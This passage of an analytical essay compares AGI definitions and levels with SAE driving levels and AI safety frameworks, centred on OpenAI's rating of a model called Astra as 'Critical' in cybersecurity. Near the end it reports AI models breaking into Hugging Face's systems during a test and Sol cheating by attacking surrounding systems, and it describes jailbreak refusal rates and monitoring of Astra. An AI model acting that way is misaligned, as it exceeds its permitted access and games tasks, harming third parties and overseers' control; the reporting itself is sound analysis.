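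#### The sceptics' case

One proposal in the comparison is Marcus's own. He and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus referred to the list in his reply to Huang.

Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he had also helped develop the definition behind the AGI Score, and because several of the ten tasks seem to Forrester more like superintelligence than AGI. The complaint is reasonable, since a critic with two definitions can always use the one a system fails, but a company can just as easily choose the definition its system passes.

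Before Astra appeared, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had made a more general case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to a *Nature* essay arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence. They argued that high benchmark scores don't establish general intelligence, partly because companies can train for the tests and partly because a system can give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

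Their best example is a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two groups often reached the same verdict. But when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

This challenges DeepMind's principle of grading capabilities and ignoring processes. A defender could reply that the difference also shows up in behaviour, so a better test would detect it by giving credit to systems that withhold judgement when they should. On that view, the study is a reason to improve the tests, and levels can still be based on results.

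Other parts of the argument are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI solutions to isolated Erdős problems as mainly fast searching and recombining of known techniques. OpenAI claimed a much larger set of mathematical results in autumn 2026, and at least those that hold up need a separate answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that AGI had a broadly stable meaning until recent redefinitions weakened it. That is doubtful, since a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

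#### Forrester's verdict

Forrester agrees with Huang that AGI is here, but calls it "barely competent". Unlike Huang, it had published its criteria a year earlier, in August 2025, when it defined AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools.

Forrester gives Astra full credit for tools because the model wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3 games. Forrester thinks Astra only just passes on learning, since it loses whatever it learns when the session ends. Collaboration is the weakest of the three. Astra can ask what a user wants, but it doesn't adapt to that person over months as a colleague would.

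Forrester followed good practice by writing down its criteria first, which lets readers find a problem with its verdict. Its definition of AGI requires software to act autonomously across domains, but its first stage requires only effective work within one domain under close supervision. A system can therefore be a "competent AGI" on Forrester's scale without meeting Forrester's definition of AGI.

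### Who writes, certifies and revises a level

Forrester wrote its criteria, scored Astra against them, and then invited clients to book a session about what the result meant for their plans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes DAF-AGI, a method for examining arrangements like this. One part scores a definition of AGI as low, partial or high on each of five criteria, and the other records who controls the definition and what they stand to gain.

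DeepMind's levels receive two high scores and three partial ones:

| Question | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could competent people agree on the result of a test? | partial | the scheme describes future benchmarks but doesn't supply one |
| Does the definition require breadth? | high | generality is one of its dimensions |
| Is it clear whether AGI must be autonomous? | high | autonomy has its own scale |
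| Is the standard of comparison precise? | partial | the human percentiles need further specification |
| Will results stay comparable over time? | partial | no established procedure governs revisions |

The ten-ability definition behind the AGI Score does slightly better, with three high scores and two partial ones. The definition in OpenAI's charter gets "partial" on all five. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* doesn't combine the scores into a total, because a total would hide the differences the method is meant to reveal.

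These scores are the judgement of one person, Aguilera Briones, who designed the criteria, chose the definitions and did all the scoring. No independent raters have tested whether they would reach the same results. Aguilera Briones states this in the preprint and calls the work a plausibility argument, not a validation.

The high score for breadth shows why a second rater would be useful. Under the preprint's rule, a definition must either fix its range of domains in advance, so that nobody can change it after seeing a system's results, or require systems to cope with conditions they weren't prepared for. DeepMind's scheme has no fixed list of tasks and doesn't settle whether systems must learn new skills. OpenAI's charter gets only "partial" because whoever applies it has to choose the occupations. By the same reasoning, a rater could easily give DeepMind "partial" too.

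The scores also depend on treating a definition as a way to settle publicly whether a system is AGI. The preprint acknowledges that a definition meant to help people talk to each other can be vaguer, and that one meant for forecasting should be tied to measurable trends. Three partial scores are therefore a fair reason not to use DeepMind's levels to settle a contract, but a much weaker reason to avoid them in conversation.

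#### The power behind the definition

The second part of the method applies to any scheme, however well someone has worded it. Applied to the cases above, its main questions give these answers:

| Standard | Who wrote it | Who decides that a system has met it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels | DeepMind researchers | no agreed body | its authors |
| OpenAI's stages | OpenAI | OpenAI, for its own announcements | OpenAI |
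| AGI clause before October 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI | both companies |
| AGI clause from October 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI, then an expert panel | both companies |
| Forrester's stages | Forrester | Forrester | Forrester |

The expert panel is the only arrangement in the table that required an outsider to confirm the decision, and the companies changed the terms again six months later.

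An author's financial interest doesn't show that a definition is biased. DeepMind rated its own chatbot, Bard, at the same low level as its rivals' models, and the preprint finds no evidence of a strategic motive for this. But readers have to place a lot of trust in a company that writes the standard, grades its own system and can revise the standard afterwards. Less trust would be needed if an outside body chose the tasks and certified the results.

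Revisions are harder to get right. The preprint recommends applying new rules only to future results and keeping old results open to comparison. It praises ARC Prize for openly replacing its first benchmark with a harder one and explaining why, but notes that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. DeepMind's proposed "living" benchmark would have this problem every time testers added tasks. Testers could reduce the problem by keeping a fixed core of old tasks and reporting scores on it separately.

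The preprint's main concern is people who use a definition but have no say in it. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their clause when it no longer suited them. A government that adopted a company's threshold for its own rules would have no part in such negotiations, and the company might change the threshold. Aguilera Briones, whose wider research is about this kind of dependence, admits a professional interest in the conclusion.

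A shared definition of AGI lets auditors compare results across borders and saves small countries the cost of maintaining their own, so not every country needs to write one. The preprint advises a government that borrows a definition to keep enough expertise to check whether a system meets it, to challenge the definition where it fits local needs badly, and to refuse revisions the government doesn't accept.

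## Levels that trigger duties in driving and AI safety

Morris and colleagues modelled their levels on those for driving automation, which carmakers and regulators have used for more than a decade. Numbered levels have clearly been useful for cars, but the driving levels have a narrower purpose than AGI levels. The driving levels define what the person in the car still has to do.

### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

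SAE International, an engineers' association, first issued the driving levels in 2014, in a document known as J3016. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns each part of the driving to a person or to the system:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when something goes wrong | Where the system works |
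|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | person | person | person | no system |
| 1 | system does one, person does the other | person | person | limited conditions |
| 2 | system | person | person | limited conditions |
| 3 | system | system | person, after an alert or an obvious fault | limited conditions |
| 4 | system | system | system | limited conditions |
| 5 | system | system | system | wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

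At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road all the time, because the system can't recognize some events. At Level 3 she can stop watching, but must be ready to drive when the system alerts her. At Level 4 she is a passenger. If she is asleep when the car reaches the end of the motorway, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop.

A level applies to a feature, not to a whole car. The same car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and the level in effect changes as the driver switches between them.

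### Whether Level 4 is better than Level 3

In 2021, SAE called its driving automation levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", and wrote that they imply no hierarchy of merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment.

Its best example is the driverless airport shuttle, which has run on enclosed tracks for decades and is Level 4 because nobody on board has to take over. A Level 3 car that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs much more advanced technology, despite its lower level.

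The SAE driving levels haven't reached the market in numerical order. According to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, Waymo launched the first Level 4 robotaxi service in 2020, a year before Honda became the first company to sell a Level 3 car. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

"Nominal" is a slight overstatement, though, because the levels have an order. In the table, the system takes over more of the driving at each step up to Level 4, and readers would lose that pattern if SAE swapped the numbers 2 and 4. Elsewhere in the same document, SAE describes the levels as a "step-wise progression". But the order reflects how much the system does, and people are mistaken when they read it as an order of difficulty or progress.

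Unlike the earlier steps, the step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only where the system can drive and leaves the division of work between person and system the same. SAE acknowledges that the system's role and the conditions it can handle are separate dimensions, which it combined into one list for simplicity. DeepMind's grid is better designed in this respect because it separates performance from generality.

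Tesla's driver assistance, which Kommersant gives as an example of Level 2, may work on roads across a whole country, but the driver has to supervise it. A passenger in a Waymo robotaxi, which is Level 4, can sleep, but only within the area the service covers. The levels don't show which company is closer to a car that can drive itself anywhere. SAE says an accurate description of a feature has to give both its level and its operating conditions. It also warns against calling a robotaxi confined to a city centre "fully automated", since a person who can't drive still couldn't use it to reach places outside the centre.

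### Manufacturers declare the level

SAE wrote in 2021 that the levels are "assigned, rather than measured". It judged that specifying tests to conclusively establish a feature's level would be impractical, so the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do.

A Level 5 feature that encounters a road it can't handle doesn't automatically drop to Level 4. A prototype Level 4 car stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. A driver who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over.

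Manufacturers can't choose any level they like. A feature that sometimes relies on a person to take over in an emergency doesn't meet the definition of Level 4. Under the 2016 US federal policy, manufacturers determined the level themselves, but the road safety agency also told them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

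The analogy between driving levels and AGI levels is weakest when it comes to what a developer can decide. A carmaker can decide whether a driver has to watch the road, because that is partly an instruction to the driver, but an AI company can't make a system as good as the median skilled adult just by intending it to be. The driving levels are good evidence that a numbered scheme can classify systems without measuring them, but no evidence that numbered levels can measure how capable a system is.

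### Confusion on the road

The first benefit of the driving levels was a common vocabulary, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a ten-year review. SAE published the review itself, but the claim is plausible. Defenders of AGI levels hope for the same benefit.

Even so, a writer in SAE's own magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, called the levels "perpetually controversial" in 2021. Analysts at S&P Global Mobility report that much of the criticism concerns the move from Level 2 to Level 3. For example, J3016 requires a Level 3 system to alert the driver with enough time to respond, but critics ask how much time is safe.

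In September 2026 SAE rewrote its short descriptions of the levels to make the differences clearer. "Partial driving automation" is now "driver support for steering AND speed", followed by a reminder that the driver has to supervise continually. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) also warns that it is not a safety standard.

Marketing has made the levels harder to understand. SAE rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 because each level assigns the driver a definite role. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that carmakers in China nevertheless advertised "L2.9 smart driving". The driver of a "Level 2.9" car has to watch the road as much as the driver of any other Level 2 car, but a buyer could easily take 2.9 to mean that the car needs almost no supervision.

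The same article describes a crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025. A driver using an assistance system let go of the wheel about 13 seconds before the car hit a broken-down lorry, killing a family of three. Investigators mainly blamed distraction and over-reliance on the system. The crash shows the danger of overestimating a Level 2 system, but the driver's trust may have come from an advertisement or months of driving without trouble rather than from the level number.

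### What happens when a level has legal consequences

The duties come from governments that use J3016's categories in their own rules, since the standard itself imposes no requirements. Separate United Nations regulations cover advanced Level 2 systems, where the driver stays responsible, and Level 3 lane-keeping systems. China has issued one mandatory standard for Level 2 and another for Levels 3 and 4. Under the Chinese rules, carmakers will bear some legal responsibility for accidents from Level 3 upwards. Previously, they often avoided blame by arguing that the system only assisted the driver, who should have paid attention.

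Liability is one reason carmakers have lost interest in Level 3, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Early systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h. BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series, S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two of its models, and Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. All three are turning to "Level 2+", an unofficial name for hands-free systems that a driver still has to supervise.

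These companies are improving their Level 2 systems and avoiding a level that costs them more than it earns. Someone who used the levels to track progress might mistakenly think that they were going backwards.

Legal duties also give manufacturers a reason to claim a lower level than they otherwise would. AI companies usually have the opposite incentive, because announcing that AGI has arrived attracts customers and investors and imposes no new duties.

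### Safety levels for AI

Some AI companies use levels to decide how carefully to handle a dangerous model. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, modelling them loosely on biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the leading models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. It required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic issued a new version of the policy in 2026.

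OpenAI has a similar scheme, the Preparedness Framework, which gives a model separate levels for biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The 2025 version has two levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at "Critical" could create new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's management decides.

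In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working code to exploit them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

#### Acting before the evidence is complete

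OpenAI first discussed this level for Astra on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of testing it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). But OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

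Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but added them because it could no longer rule that out.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might do this. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the harm they would prevent if it does. The safeguards are worth having when

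p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, they are worth having at any probability above 2%. A developer that waited until it was 95% sure would usually act much too late.

A precautionary level therefore reflects a judgement about what to do, and may be weak evidence of what the model can do. In this example, a developer should apply the safeguards to a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Anyone who counted that model as proof that AI had reached the ability in question would have a 90% chance of being wrong.

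#### From test results to "Critical"

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three main pieces of evidence.

The first was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

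Finally, experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a user's computer when the user opened a web file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user account and gained full control.

These results are impressive, and they are much closer to the ability in question than an exam score is to general intelligence. Deciding whether they meet the first condition still takes judgement, because that condition is about unknown flaws and the perfect score was on known ones. The condition also requires success against "many" systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, but "many" is no more precise than "most" in DeepMind's definition of a Competent AGI,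 so OpenAI had to decide how much evidence was enough.

The vagueness does less harm here because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If OpenAI was wrong to rate Astra Critical, some customers face unnecessary restrictions, but if it had wrongly kept the rating at High, it might have released a powerful hacking tool with too little protection. It is much less obvious which mistake would be worse in deciding whether a system is AGI.

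#### What the level changed

Once Astra was rated Critical, OpenAI had to guard against criminals using the model and against the model itself making unauthorized attacks, both during development and after release. Other OpenAI models had already made such an attack in July. During a test of their hacking skills, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. When tested on attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, while Sol refused 59%. Refusals alone still don't provide enough protection. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate software to detect misuse, and monitors Astra's reasoning and actions so that it can stop unauthorized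 actions.

Another test gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

Customers were affected too, because OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

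Astra's level caused only some of its delay. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI still launched Astra on 3 September, two days after calling it Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's framework allowed the release as long as the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough, and OpenAI judged that they did.

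### Four differences from AGI levels

The driving levels and OpenAI's safety levels have features that DeepMind's general levels mostly lack:

| | Driving levels | "Critical" in cybersecurity | DeepMind's general levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | driving on roads | finding and exploiting security flaws | most cognitive tasks |
| Criteria | who drives, watches and takes over | two written conditions | human percentiles on tasks that nobody has yet chosen |
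| Who decides | the manufacturer, sometimes with a regulator's review | OpenAI's management | nobody in particular |
| Consequence | the driver's duties and, under some laws, the carmaker's liability | safeguards during development and before release | none |

Of these, the narrow scope probably helps most, because it makes the criteria easier to write and test. A team of security experts can try to find out within a few weeks whether a model can break into a browser, but no team could test a model on most cognitive tasks in that time, even if everyone agreed on which tasks to include.

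A level that triggers a duty still needs a clear definition. The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft showed that attaching a duty to a vague term doesn't make the term clearer and can give people more reason to fight over it.

A level with a narrow scope and reasonable criteria can be very useful for decisions even if it doesn't measure progress. A fairground height sign keeps small children off a ride, though it is no use for tracking how fast they grow. The "Critical" level determined which security rules OpenAI's engineers had to follow in September, but it doesn't show how well Astra writes, plans or learns.

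OpenAI's scale doesn't even track progress in cybersecurity very well. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and its later models stayed at High until Astra, although OpenAI strengthened its safeguards with every launch. The models' test scores are a better measure of how much they improved over those months.

AGI levels could work in the same way if someone defined them more narrowly. For example, a government might require an independent audit of any system that matches the median skilled adult on a published list of office tasks. Officials could apply that rule without deciding whether the system was AGI, and the list would probably be more useful to them than the name of the level.

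### Companies that write their own thresholds

The most serious objection to the safety levels is that a developer can change them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI called the first version of its framework "a living document" in 2023 and has since revised it substantially. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the first version had four levels, and the 2025 version kept only the top two. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies. Goldman and Kahn (2025) covered this change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under the headline that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk".

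The meaning of "Critical" also seems to have changed. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog post criticizing the framework, describes the original Critical level as the point at which a developer should stop training. In 2026, OpenAI released a Critical model within two days. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critic's response to the 2025 version, complains that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what it would do about Critical models and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, OpenAI decided much of what reaching Critical would require only as it approached the threshold, when it had most to lose from a strict rule.

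OpenAI was revising the framework again in August 2026, as Astra approached the threshold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the old text dated from 2023 and OpenAI was introducing tougher safeguards.

A company can have good reasons to revise its rules. Nobody in 2023 knew exactly what a dangerous model would look like, and a company that refused to learn from the Hugging Face incident would be less safe. OpenAI has also accepted delays under its own rules. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But outsiders can't easily tell a revision that corrects a mistake from one that removes an obstacle, because the same company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and makes the decision.

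SAE revises its levels too, most recently in September 2026, but no carmaker can revise them alone. A joint committee of SAE and the International Organization for Standardization prepared the 2021 edition, which marks each technical change since the previous edition with a line in the margin. Carmakers still declare the levels of their own systems, but they have to use the same definitions as their competitors.

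AI companies face some outside pressure. OpenAI asked government agencies and independent safety organizations to test Astra, and a committee of its foundation's board can oversee its decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a document explaining how its practices align with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. None of this gives an outsider control over the threshold. A modest improvement would be to fix the threshold for each model before testing begins and keep it until release, so that the company couldn't change it after seeing the results.
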